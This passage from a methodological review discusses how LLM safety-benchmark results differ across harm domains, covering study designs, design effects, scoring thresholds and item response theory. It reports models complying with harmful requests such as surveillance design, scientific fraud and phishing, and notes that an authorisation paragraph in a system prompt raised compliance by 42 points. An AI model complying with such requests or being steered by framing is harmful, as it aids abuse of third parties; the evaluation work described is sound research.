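The phrasing of the requests differed between domains. By Bugaud's count, 47% of the harmful prompts present the task as engineering, with words such as "design" or "pipeline". These prompts are concentrated in surveillance and scientific fraud, the two domains where models complied most. In the domains with low compliance, most prompts name the harm in plain criminal terms. Models may therefore be responding to the engineering language as much as to the subject.

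Some of the engineering language comes with the subject, since a person who wants a surveillance system would naturally ask for a design. But a trafficker could also describe the job as a logistics problem. Bugaud proposes removing the engineering language and testing the prompts again to measure how much it contributes. This cannot be measured from the existing data because each scenario has only one wording of each kind.

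The ranking of domains can also depend on the scoring threshold. Models comply with labour abuses about 25 points more often than with election interference at a threshold of 3, but about 4 points less often at a threshold of 4. The responses are identical in both comparisons, so a reader who sees only one threshold could draw the wrong conclusion about which domain is safer. Surveillance has the highest compliance rate at either threshold.

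### How much the choice of scenarios matters

Bugaud attributes 36% of the variation in scores to domain, 26% to differences between scenarios within a domain and 15% to the model. The remaining 24% comes from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular scenarios. These shares depend on which domains and models the study included. Bugaud deliberately chose some harms that have a dedicated criminal law and some that do not. Domain would probably have accounted for a smaller share if the domains had been more alike.

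With only 20 scenarios per domain, the domain averages would differ somewhat by chance even if the domains were equally safe. The size of this chance variation can be estimated from the study's sums of squares, which measure how much variation each source accounts for. The sum for scenarios within domains is 206.2 over 133 independent differences (19 in each of seven domains), or 1.55 per difference. The seven domain averages have six independent differences, so chance alone would give them a sum of about 6 × 1.55 = 9.3. The actual sum is 279.1, about 30 times as large.

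The published intervals are nevertheless too narrow for comparing domains in general. They treat the 100 combinations of model and scenario in each domain as independent, but five models answering the same scenario tend to find it easy or hard to refuse together. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

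design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster. Each scenario is a cluster of five models, and the sums of squares imply a ρ of about 0.42 once average differences between models are removed. The design effect is therefore 1 + 4 × 0.42 = 2.7. The 100 combinations carry about as much information as 37 independent ones, and the intervals should be about √2.7 = 1.6 times as wide. (This probably overcorrects, because the published intervals already include some variation between models. The value of ρ also comes from the five-point scores rather than the yes-or-no rates.)

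Even with this correction, the gap between surveillance and trafficking is 71 points with a margin of error of about 13. The gap between surveillance and scientific fraud is 16 points with a margin of about 16, so the order of those two is uncertain.

That calculation treats the scenarios as random draws from their domains, but somebody chose them. The last column of the table shows how much the choice could matter. Models complied with 66.7% of requests about evading environmental regulations and only 36.7% of those about grant fraud. A study with only those two sub-topics would have ranked environmental crime as less safe than scientific fraud, the reverse of the published order. By contrast, every sub-topic in trafficking had a lower compliance rate than any in surveillance. Each sub-topic contains few scenarios, so the highest and lowest rates partly reflect chance.

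Domain boundaries are also a choice. The 84.4% in the labour row is for worker surveillance, which could just as well belong under surveillance. That figure probably represents 38 of 45 responses, from three scenarios. If so, moving those scenarios to surveillance would lower the labour rate from 49.7% to about 44%.

Bugaud repeated the test on five closed models through GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant. Average compliance was 16.4% for scientific fraud, 9.4% for surveillance, 3.7% each for labour and environmental crime, and zero for the other three domains. The two most permissive domains were the same as before, but the largest gap shrank from 71 percentage points to 16. Most of the compliance with scientific fraud came from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, which complied 35.0% and 40.4% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never complied. The size of a domain gap therefore depends heavily on which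 models are tested. Because the repeat used the same 140 scenarios, it does not show whether other scenarios would rank the domains differently.

### A vendor's comparison of ten domains

Contreras (2026) compares ten domains in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*. The study comes from Aymara, a company that makes safety-testing software. Contreras presents that software and argues that developers need tools like it. For each domain, the software turned a written policy into 25 prompts. Twenty commercial models answered the prompts in May and June 2025, and the software marked each response safe or unsafe. A human reviewer who could not see the software's marks agreed with 93% of them in a sample of 226.

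The average safe-response rate was 95.7% for misinformation, 91.8% for malicious use, 53.8% for unqualified professional advice and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. All 20 models took all ten tests, which used broadly the same method to generate and score prompts.

The policies, however, set very different standards. The privacy policy forbids content falsely attributed to real people, and one prompt asks for song lyrics presented as coming from Adele's next album. A model that labelled its lyrics as an original creation passed, while one that described them as a leak failed. The malicious-use test includes a request for a phishing email to steal bank details, which most people would consider more dangerous than the lyrics, but a failure on either prompt counts equally. Contreras suggests that developers may see impersonation of public figures as creative or satirical. If so, the low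 privacy score partly reflects that Aymara's policy is stricter than the developers' own rules.

Contreras also generated the prompts differently across domains. For hate speech, copyright and sexually explicit content, he gave the software examples to imitate. For sexually explicit content, he also told it to write realistic, adversarial requests. The average safe rate for those prompts was 60.0%, and nobody knows what it would have been with the default instructions. Contreras dropped 24 prompts because the software had scored them inconsistently. Five of these were about professional advice, and none were about malicious use or illegal activities.

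Clustering is a bigger problem with 20 models. Privacy has 22 remaining prompts and 440 responses. If responses to the same prompt had the correlation of 0.42 found in the seven-domain study, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.42 = 9.0, and the effective sample size would be about 49. Testing more models would hardly help, because the effective sample size could not exceed 22/0.42 = 52. The margin of error for the gap between misinformation and privacy would be about 13 points, which is small compared with a gap of 71 but larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring domains.

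Contreras tests the differences with an analysis of variance, which compares variation between groups with variation within them. The ratio of the two, F, is 37.37 for domains and only 1.68 for models, and no two models differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Contreras attributes this lack of significant differences to the small number of domains, but the choice of test also contributes, because it treats the large differences between domains as noise when comparing models, even though every model took every test.

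The published ratios are enough to redo the calculation. Domain accounts for 64% of the variation in the 200 scores and model for 15%. The remaining 21% is specific to combinations of the two. Removing domain from the noise raises F for models from 1.68 to about 6.4. The 64% for domain is not comparable to the 36% in the seven-domain study, because Contreras averaged over prompts before the analysis, which removed most of the variation between prompts from the total.

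### When the models differ between domains

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covers finance, law and medicine. For each domain, the team generated 1,000 candidate requests that violate the profession's code of ethics, such as a question about how to leak client information to the press. Three experts in the field reviewed each request, and only unanimous decisions counted. This left 911 requests in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. Two judge models rated every response from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

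The method of construction, the judges and the scale were the same in all three domains, but the codes of ethics differed. The experts' filter also removed more requests in medicine and law, where the experts disagreed more often about what counts as harmful. The remaining medical requests may be unusually clear-cut, which could make models look safer in medicine than they would on borderline cases.

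Only ten of the 19 models took all three tests. The other nine were specialised, three for each field, and took only their own field's test. Hui and colleagues report that several specialised models did worst, especially in law and finance. This could be because the subjects are harder, specialisation weakens safety, or these models were weak to begin with. One legal model was trained in Chinese and received translated prompts. A fair comparison of the domains would use only the ten models that took all three tests.

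In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) show how much the choice of models can affect safety results. They gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones.

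That comparison does not adjust for model size or release date. Size is unavailable for most proprietary models, so the 49-point difference may be partly due to size. Among 45 open-weight models, Nakao and Takemoto estimated the effects of size and date together. A model one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) had a violation rate 10.5 points lower, and a model released one standard deviation later had a rate 13.0 points lower. If one domain's scores came from models that were both larger and newer by these amounts, the choice of models alone would create a gap of 23.5 points, assuming the effects carried over.

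The study also compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts, which separates the effect of specialisation from that of the underlying model. The finance, law and medicine study could not do this. The medical versions had violation rates 3.4 points lower on average, but only seven of the 14 improved, and the difference was not statistically significant. Medical training made some families of models safer and others less safe, so results from three specialised models are weak evidence about medicine as a domain.

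Even within this one medical setting, two different models wrote the prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote the instructions for six of the nine categories of harm but refused to write the other three, so Nakao and Takemoto used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for those. Device manipulation, one of the three, had a relatively high violation rate in most model families. The published example, an order to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine, sounds much like a legitimate request. The rate may be high because the harm in these instructions is hard to recognise, whichever model wrote them.

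### How scoring moves results within cybersecurity

Differences in scoring can create large gaps even within one domain. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. These benchmarks test knowledge and skill rather than safety, but many safety tests also use software to extract an answer from a response and decide whether to count it.

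Gemma-4 scored 100% on a task about the root causes of software vulnerabilities and 9.5% on SecEval, another cybersecurity benchmark, but problems with testing and scoring distorted both results. On the first task, the software could read only two of the model's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the official score left out the unreadable ones. The SecEval score was low partly because the instructions led the model to give a single answer to questions that required several. Berriche and colleagues then reran both tests with standardised prompts, settings and scoring.

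| How the tests were run and scored | Root-cause task | SecEval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official method | 100.0% | 9.5% | +90.5 points |
| Unreadable answers counted as wrong | 0.2% | 9.5% | −9.3 points |
| Standardised method | 70.9% | 78.3% | −7.4 points |

If the two tests had covered different domains, the first row would have looked like an enormous difference between domains.

Some of the audit's other comparisons held the model's responses fixed. On one benchmark, the specialised model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole response had to match the correct answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Such a large gap was not typical, as the median difference among the eight models affected by the choice of extraction rule was 1.3 points. An evaluator should therefore look for individual models whose answers the software cannot read, because an average over models could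 hide them.

A technical failure that produces an unreadable or empty response can make a model look less capable on one test and safer on another. A knowledge test usually counts the response as wrong, while a test of harmful requests may count it as a refusal. Bugaud counted empty responses as refusals for 22 prompts to which Copilot repeatedly returned nothing.

Berriche and colleagues also compared pairs of tasks meant to measure the same skill. Two tests of rating vulnerabilities ranked the ten models quite differently, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order. For two tests of identifying attackers, the correlation was 0.24. The tests in each pair had different scoring rules, so benchmarks can disagree even when they cover the same subject.

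### Benchmarks nested in domains

Most comparisons between coding, medicine and cybersecurity take one existing benchmark from each. Statisticians call these benchmarks nested in the domains, because each belongs to only one. *aiXamine* (2026), a system for testing models on many kinds of safety and security, has a similar structure. It measures the security of generated code with CyberSecEval 3 and excessive refusal with four other tests. A difference between its scores for the two could come from the model's behaviour or from the choice of tests.

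Suppose D is the average score a model would get in a domain over all reasonable benchmarks, and B is how far a particular benchmark departs from that average. With one benchmark for cybersecurity (C) and one for medicine (M),

observed gap = (D_C − D_M) + (B_C − B_M) + sampling error.

Adding more benchmark items reduces only the sampling error. No regression or weighting method can separate the first difference from the second without outside information about the benchmarks.

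Safety results can differ greatly between benchmarks in the same domain. In medicine, the best chatbot in the physicians' study described earlier gave unsafe replies to 5% of patients' questions, while the 72 models in the robot study violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases. The first study used sincere questions from patients and the second used harmful orders to a robot. The choice between these two kinds of medical prompt could easily affect a score more than the choice between medicine and another subject.

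Coding has the same problem. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious-code prompts, distinguishes requests for an explanation, such as how a program that records keystrokes works, from requests for the program itself. It cites unpublished work by the same team in which 13 coding models refused explanations more often than matching requests for code, by 4.5 to 71.8 points depending on the model. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for explanations and 60% of requests for code. It would refuse 88% of the prompts in a coding benchmark where one-fifth ask for code, and 67% in one where four-fifths do. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* also found that conclusions about refusal and compliance varied substantially between its four benchmarks.

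The design effect shows how little information a single benchmark gives about its domain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true safe-response rate in a domain averages 80% across benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two items from the same benchmark then have a correlation of 10²/(80 × 20) = 0.0625. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.0625 = 63, so the 1,000 items give about as much information as 16 items drawn independently from all the benchmarks in the domain. The table applies this to a gap between two such domains.

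| Benchmarks in each domain | Items in each benchmark | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.2 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 14.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 points |

Writing ten times as many items for the same benchmark reduces the standard error by one point, while spreading those items over ten benchmarks reduces it by about ten points. An analyst who ignored the nesting of items within benchmarks would calculate a standard error of only 1.8 points for the second row and might report a chance difference between benchmarks as a real difference between domains.

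Two benchmarks per domain are the minimum for estimating how much benchmarks vary, but the estimate is very rough. With two, a 95% interval for the gap between domains would extend about 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual two. With five, it would extend about 2.3. The benchmarks also need to be reasonably independent, since five tests with the same template and judge would have the same faults.

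Another benchmark can also help explain a gap between domains. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, provides an example from capability testing. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer's visual interface.

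The computer-use benchmark OSWorld gives models an image of the screen. Its makers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests that clumsy tools rather than difficult tasks were responsible. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where METR points out that mouse clicks might not be the explanation because models can read the structure of a web page as text. Both horizon estimates are rough because, for benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

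Testing models on the same tasks makes comparisons between them more precise, but comparisons between domains do not get this benefit. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The uncertainty about the difference between two models is somewhat smaller, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both their scores. Two domains have different tasks, so an unusually hard set in one domain lowers only that domain's score and changes the measured difference between them.

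The seven-domain and ten-domain studies partly avoid the nesting problem because each uses one method of writing and scoring prompts throughout. If the judge is equally strict in every domain, for example, its strictness affects every domain's score. Features that varied with the subject, such as engineering language or strict policies, could still confound the comparison. The best test of those would be to run both methods on the same domains. If surveillance scored worst with both Bugaud's scenarios and prompts generated from a policy, the wording of one set could no longer explain the result.

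### How the gaps compare with experimental effects

Each 71-point gap is the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring domains in its study. These gaps are larger than most effects that experimenters have produced by changing one feature, but experiments usually report an average effect. It is fairer to compare those effects with the average difference over all pairs of domains.

| Study | What differs | Difference in score |
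|---|---|---|
| Bugaud, open-weight models | Two most extreme of seven domains | 71 points |
| Bugaud, open-weight models | Average pair of domains | 32 points |
| Contreras | Two most extreme of ten domains | 71 points |
| Contreras | Average pair of domains | 24 points |
| Gringras | Open-ended questions instead of multiple choice | −9 to +20 points, depending on the benchmark |
| Gringras | Map-reduce scaffold instead of a direct call | −7 points |
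| Cartagena and Teixeira | A paragraph about authorisation in GPT-5.2's system prompt | +42 points |
| Gugg and colleagues | The same HarmBench requests moved from social media to chemical engineering | 12 to 26 points less safe |

A format effect of 20 points creates a 20-point gap only if one domain is entirely multiple choice and the other entirely open-ended. Format therefore could not produce a 71-point gap by itself, and neither of the two large studies mixed formats in this way. A typical gap of 24 to 32 points is less certain to reflect a real difference between domains, because comparisons between separately built benchmarks often combine different formats, system prompts and models. Several of these differences together could create a gap of that size or hide a real one.

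The experiment by Gugg and colleagues comes closest to changing only the subject. On HarmBench, the effect was about as large as, or somewhat smaller than, the average gap between domains in the two observational studies. On Do-Not-Answer, it was small and not always in the same direction. The comparison is rough because the experiment used older models and different domains, but it suggests that much of a 71-point gap comes from what the requests ask for, how they are worded and where the scoring cutoff is set, rather than from the subject alone.

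## Statistical models of item difficulty and model ability

A safe-response rate of 60% can come from a cautious model that faced hard items or a careless model that faced easy ones. Evaluators cannot tell these cases apart from one model's responses, but they can by comparing responses from a hundred models to see which items nearly every model fails and which models fail items that the others pass. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams, uses this pattern to estimate every item's difficulty and every test taker's ability at the same time.

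Item response theory (IRT) cannot separate hard cybersecurity items from unsafe behaviour in cybersecurity without an extra assumption. Doing so would solve much of the problem of comparing domains. IRT can still help show whether a domain's score reflects safety, skill or a quirk of the test.

### The two-parameter model

The most common version gives the probability of a safe response as

P(safe) = logistic(a(θ − b)),

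where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The model's ability, θ, is its tendency to give whatever response the benchmark counts as safe. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a safe response is as likely as not. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the probability rises around that point. A "hard" item in this sense is one that few models handle safely, which may be a cleverly disguised request rather than a difficult problem.

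Suppose the forum question about login attempts has discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 1. A model with θ = 0.5 then responds safely with probability logistic(2 × (0.5 − 1)) = logistic(−1), or 27%. For a model with θ = 1.5, the probability is 73%. If a were 0.5, the two probabilities would be 44% and 56%, and a response to the question would be much weaker evidence of which model is safer.

Suppose the model with θ = 0.5 takes a test made up entirely of such questions, and a model with θ = −0.5 takes an easier test, where every question has a = 2 and b = −1. The first model scores 27% and the second 73%, although the first is safer. The first model would have scored 95% on the easier test. An evaluator can work this out without giving either model the other's test, as long as enough other models have taken both.

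Fitting the statistical model means finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain the observed responses. This requires each AI model's result on each item, not only the averages. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a rigorous science of AI evaluation depends on such item-level data.

The items also need to be ones that some models pass and others fail. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, wanted to analyse four sets of harmful prompts from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of the time on average, and nearly every model passed nearly every item. Only the results on the fourth, HarmBench, varied enough to analyse.

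Too few models can be as much of a problem as too little variation. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing. Exams for people may have thousands of test takers, whereas an AI benchmark often has more items than models. The models may also be closely related. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a leaderboard dataset of 4,272 models, about 98% of which were community-made variants, mostly of a small set of related base models. Thousands of near-copies provide much less information about an item than thousands of independent models would.

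### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-parameter model to responses from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Two of the four authors are independent researchers, and the two senior authors are from the UK AI Security Institute.

Even with that many models, the estimates were unstable at first. If an item separates the models perfectly, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. To check the estimates, the team split the models in half, found the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half, and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. The items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. Adding a penalty on extreme values raised that share to 76%.

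The team fitted each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with a valid score on every item, looking for a smaller number of underlying traits that could explain the correlations between these estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
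|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Text matching |

The first factor has the clearest interpretation. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and ability on it has correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on the other two.

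That single trait could create a gap between domains. Suppose a cybersecurity test contains only harmful requests and a medical test only harmless questions that sound alarming. Let every item have b = 0, with a = 1 in cybersecurity and a = −1 in medicine, where strictness lowers the score. A model with a strictness of 1 scores 73% in cybersecurity and 27% in medicine. A permissive model with a strictness of −1 gets the opposite scores, even though neither model treats the two subjects differently.

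The other two factors are harder to interpret. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal, yet it shares a factor with a test of common misconceptions. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the study that score responses by text matching, so the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect that method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the statistical pattern rather than validated traits. They also fitted a model with several abilities directly to the items. One criterion favoured two abilities, but adding a third still noticeably improved predictions for new models. The evidence for at least two abilities is strong, but the third is less certain.

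IRT also allows shorter tests, but their raw scores can mislead anyone comparing domains. An item gives the most information about a model when the model's probability of a safe response, P, is near 50%, since the information is a²P(1 − P). With about ten items chosen this way for each model, the team could rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard almost as the full benchmarks do (correlations of 0.92 to 0.94). But the raw safe-response rate on such a test will tend towards 50% in any domain, because the software selects items for which P is near 50%.

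### Safety scores that track general capability

A safe response can require more than one ability. The two-parameter model extends to this case by adding a term for each:

P(safe) = logistic(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d).

Here θ₁ might be a model's inclination to behave safely and θ₂ its reasoning ability. The values a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations for these two traits, and d is its easiness. The table applies the formula to two invented items with d = 0. The coding item has a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 1.5, because writing secure code depends mostly on skill. The refusal item has a₁ = 1.5 and a₂ = 0.

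| Model | Inclination to behave safely | Reasoning | Coding item | Refusal item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious but weak | 1 | −1 | 27% | 82% |
| Capable but less cautious | 0 | 1 | 82% | 50% |

The first model looks much less safe in coding and the second much safer, although each model has the same inclination and reasoning ability on both items.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that capability influences many safety scores. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, choosing the combination that varied most between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results, and it had a high rank correlation with many of the safety benchmarks they tested.

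Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure how well a model satisfies human preferences, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68, so these alignment benchmarks behaved much like capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. Their correlations do not show why the scores rise together. One possible reason is that companies that can afford to train better models may also spend more on safety training.

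*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analyzes individual questions instead of benchmark averages. Ai2 fitted a statistical model with several ability dimensions to the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks containing more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks measure reasoning and ten measure safety, but Ai2 did not give the statistical model these labels. The fit produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how strongly some of the benchmarks correlate with each.

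| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety (sign ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject | Harmful requests | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

(The published safety correlations for the harmful-request benchmarks are negative, apparently because the estimated dimension runs from safe to unsafe. The direction of such a dimension is arbitrary.)

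Models that reason better score as safer on the safety benchmark BBQ because they answer more of its bias questions correctly. They score as less safe on WMDP, another safety benchmark, because they also know more about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm. If an evaluator used a test like BBQ for one domain and a test like WMDP for another, the gap between the domains would change with every more capable generation of models, even if the models' willingness to cause harm stayed the same.

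BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of unseen responses, compared with 70% for a method that assumed each model would do about as well on every question as on the whole benchmark. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier. Ai2 also warns that a different selection of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. For instance, the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues was unlikely to find a separate reasoning factor because it included no benchmarks designed to test reasoning.

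The problem takes a different form for very weak models. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 models with between 124 million and 4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. On four of the five test suites, each response received 1 if safe, 0 if harmful and 0.5 if ambiguous or irrelevant. Ambiguous verdicts dominated and were more common for less fluent responses.

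With this scoring, a model that answers every request with gibberish gets 0.5, while a fluent model that refuses 40% of requests and complies with the rest gets 0.4. The first score would be 0 if ambiguous responses counted as harmful and 1 if they counted as safe. Shaik and colleagues found that the rankings of real models changed substantially under different treatments of these responses. A coding test with long, complicated prompts might produce more ambiguous responses than a medical test with short questions, so the treatment could also change the gap in scores between domains.

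### Adjusting for capability instead of parameter count

Like model size, capability is a confounder when one domain's scores come from more capable models than the other's. A regression that includes each model's capability score can correct for this.

Parameter count is a poor substitute for measured capability. In the study by Ren and colleagues, Llama-3 8B had a capability score of 1.10, while Falcon 40B, with five times as many parameters, scored 0.54. Llama-2 7B, almost the same size as Llama-3 8B, scored −1.86. If each point of capability raised the safe-response rate by 5 percentage points, an evaluator who matched the two Llama models on size would fail to adjust for a difference of about 15 percentage points. Among the small models, safety scores showed no consistent trend with parameter count, and the two smaller versions of GPT-2 scored higher than the larger ones on one suite.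 Developers of proprietary models often keep parameter counts secret, but an evaluator can measure the capability of any model that answers questions.

The capability score should come from benchmarks separate from the safety tests. Otherwise, the adjustment partly removes the safety score from itself. The regression should also allow the effect of capability to differ by domain, because capability affects BBQ and WMDP scores so differently.

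As with prompt length, whether to adjust for capability depends on the question. A hospital choosing between chatbots wants to know how often each one gives dangerous advice, and adjusting for capability would hide the danger that comes from poor medical knowledge.

In a crossed design, capability cannot confound the comparison in this way, but it can still help explain a gap. If the gap shrinks steadily as capability rises, lack of skill is a plausible cause.

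### Items that work differently for different models

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if two groups of test takers with the same ability have different chances of passing it. The groups could be models from two developers, or the same models answering in two formats. For formats, the two-parameter equation becomes

P(safe) = logistic(a(θ − b − δf)),

where f is 1 for the open-ended version and 0 for multiple choice, and δ is the difficulty that the open-ended version adds to this particular item. With θ = 1, a = 1, b = 0 and δ = 1, the probability of a safe response is 73% in multiple choice and 50% in open-ended form.

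The format effects in Gringras's experiment went in both directions, which suggests that δ varies between items. A DIF analysis can find the items that shift more than the rest, but it cannot detect a shift common to all items, because that looks the same as a change in the models' ability.

Stewart and colleagues tested HarmBench for differential item functioning (DIF) by developer. They grouped 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of overall refusal ability and compared the developers within each band. Of the 398 items, 13 still favoured one developer. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests that come with a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. When the team estimated a separate ability for each kind of request, only one item still showed DIF.

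Many of the apparent differences between developers may therefore have come from combining different behaviours in one score. Reproducing song lyrics, for example, depends largely on what a model memorised, and BenchMIRT found that the copyright items were much less closely related to safety than the rest of HarmBench. Two cybercrime items still stood out when the team scored each of HarmBench's seven subject areas separately. But the separate scores could also have absorbed real differences between developers, because the team estimated them from the same items it was testing.

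The two-parameter model also assumes that the same model is ahead on every item. If one model has a higher θ than another, and every item has a positive discrimination, its predicted chance of success is higher throughout. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, relaxed this assumption with the equation

logit P(correct) = θ + β − distance,

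where logit P is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer and β is the item's easiness. The software places every model and item on a two-dimensional map, and a model does better on items close to it. The team fitted this to 1,348 models and 5,761 reasoning questions. Two models that differed by only seven correct answers overall had clearly different strengths. One was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at a kind of logical deduction.

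Some groups of items on the map reflected the answer key more than the subject. In one navigation task, questions with the correct answer "yes" formed one group and those with the answer "no" formed another. Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost from its tendency to do better on particular answers. Excluding that contribution moved two models whose totals differed by 14 correct answers hundreds of places in opposite directions. In a smaller experiment with 18 models, the grouping was stronger when the evaluator scored option labels such as A or B than when it scored the option text.

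These are tests of reasoning, but a similar map could be useful for safety tests. If "cannot be determined" is usually the right answer in one domain and rarely in another, a model that favours this answer will look safer in the first. If items cluster by answer key or format, the gap between domains may have come from the test. Clustering by subject within the same format would be better evidence that models treat the subjects differently.

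### Why the scales do not connect across domains

Suppose an evaluator has dealt with all these problems and fits the two-parameter model separately to a medical test and a cybersecurity test. The estimates still cannot show in which domain the models are safer overall. To see why, add any constant c to every model's medical ability and to the difficulty of every medical item. The predicted probability becomes

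logistic(a((θ + c) − (b + c))) = logistic(a(θ − b)),

which is what it was before. The data therefore fit equally well whatever c is.

For example, suppose every item has a discrimination of 1. Three models give safe responses to 73%, 88% and 95% of the medical items and 27%, 50% and 73% of the cybersecurity items. The table shows two explanations for these rates.

| Explanation | Difficulty of medical items | Models' medical abilities | Difficulty of cybersecurity items | Models' cybersecurity abilities |
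|---|---|---|---|---|
| The medical items are easier | −2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| The models are safer in medicine | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | −1, 0, 1 |

Both explanations predict exactly the same six percentages, so more responses to the same kinds of items would not help to choose between them.

Software has to set c to some value, usually by convention. Xie and colleagues set the average ability to 0 and its variance to 1 within each domain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made a similar assumption for each benchmark. An analyst who compares average abilities across domains will find almost no difference, but only because the software set the averages that way.

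Fitting one ability for both domains does not solve the problem. It assumes that each model is equally safe in medicine and cybersecurity, so the whole gap has to appear as a difference in item difficulty. (On capability benchmarks, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, also got worse results from a single scale for all benchmarks than from separate ones.)

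The separate scales can still show how models compare with each other. An evaluator can check whether the safest model in medicine is also the safest in cybersecurity, or whether one model falls well behind the others in a single domain. In the HarmBench study, models' abilities in most pairs of subject areas other than copyright correlated at about 0.65 to 0.85. A model that refuses more cybercrime requests than other models therefore tends to refuse more chemical and biological ones too. This would be equally true if every model were much less safe in one of those areas.

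To compare overall levels, the evaluator needs a link between the scales. Different versions of an exam often share some questions, called anchor items, whose difficulty is assumed to be the same in each version. Medical and cybersecurity tests could use pairs of requests written from the same template, such as those about the pain-relief pump and the limit on login attempts. Suppose the paired requests have an average difficulty of −1.5 on the medical scale and 0.5 on the cybersecurity scale. If the requests in each pair are really equally difficult, the evaluator must add 2 to every value on the medical scale. The average model's ability then becomes 2 in medicine and stays at 0 in cybersecurity. On an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, that model would give a safe response 88% of the time in medicine and 50% in cybersecurity.

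An outside standard could also put tasks from different domains on one scale. METR's time horizons, for example, compare software and computer-use tasks by how long human professionals need to complete them. The equivalent for refusals is less clear. Experts could rate how dangerous each request is, but a security specialist and a physician may use the ratings differently. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) is more sceptical, and treats checking one safety benchmark against another as an ill-posed problem because the benchmarks target different kinds of harm.

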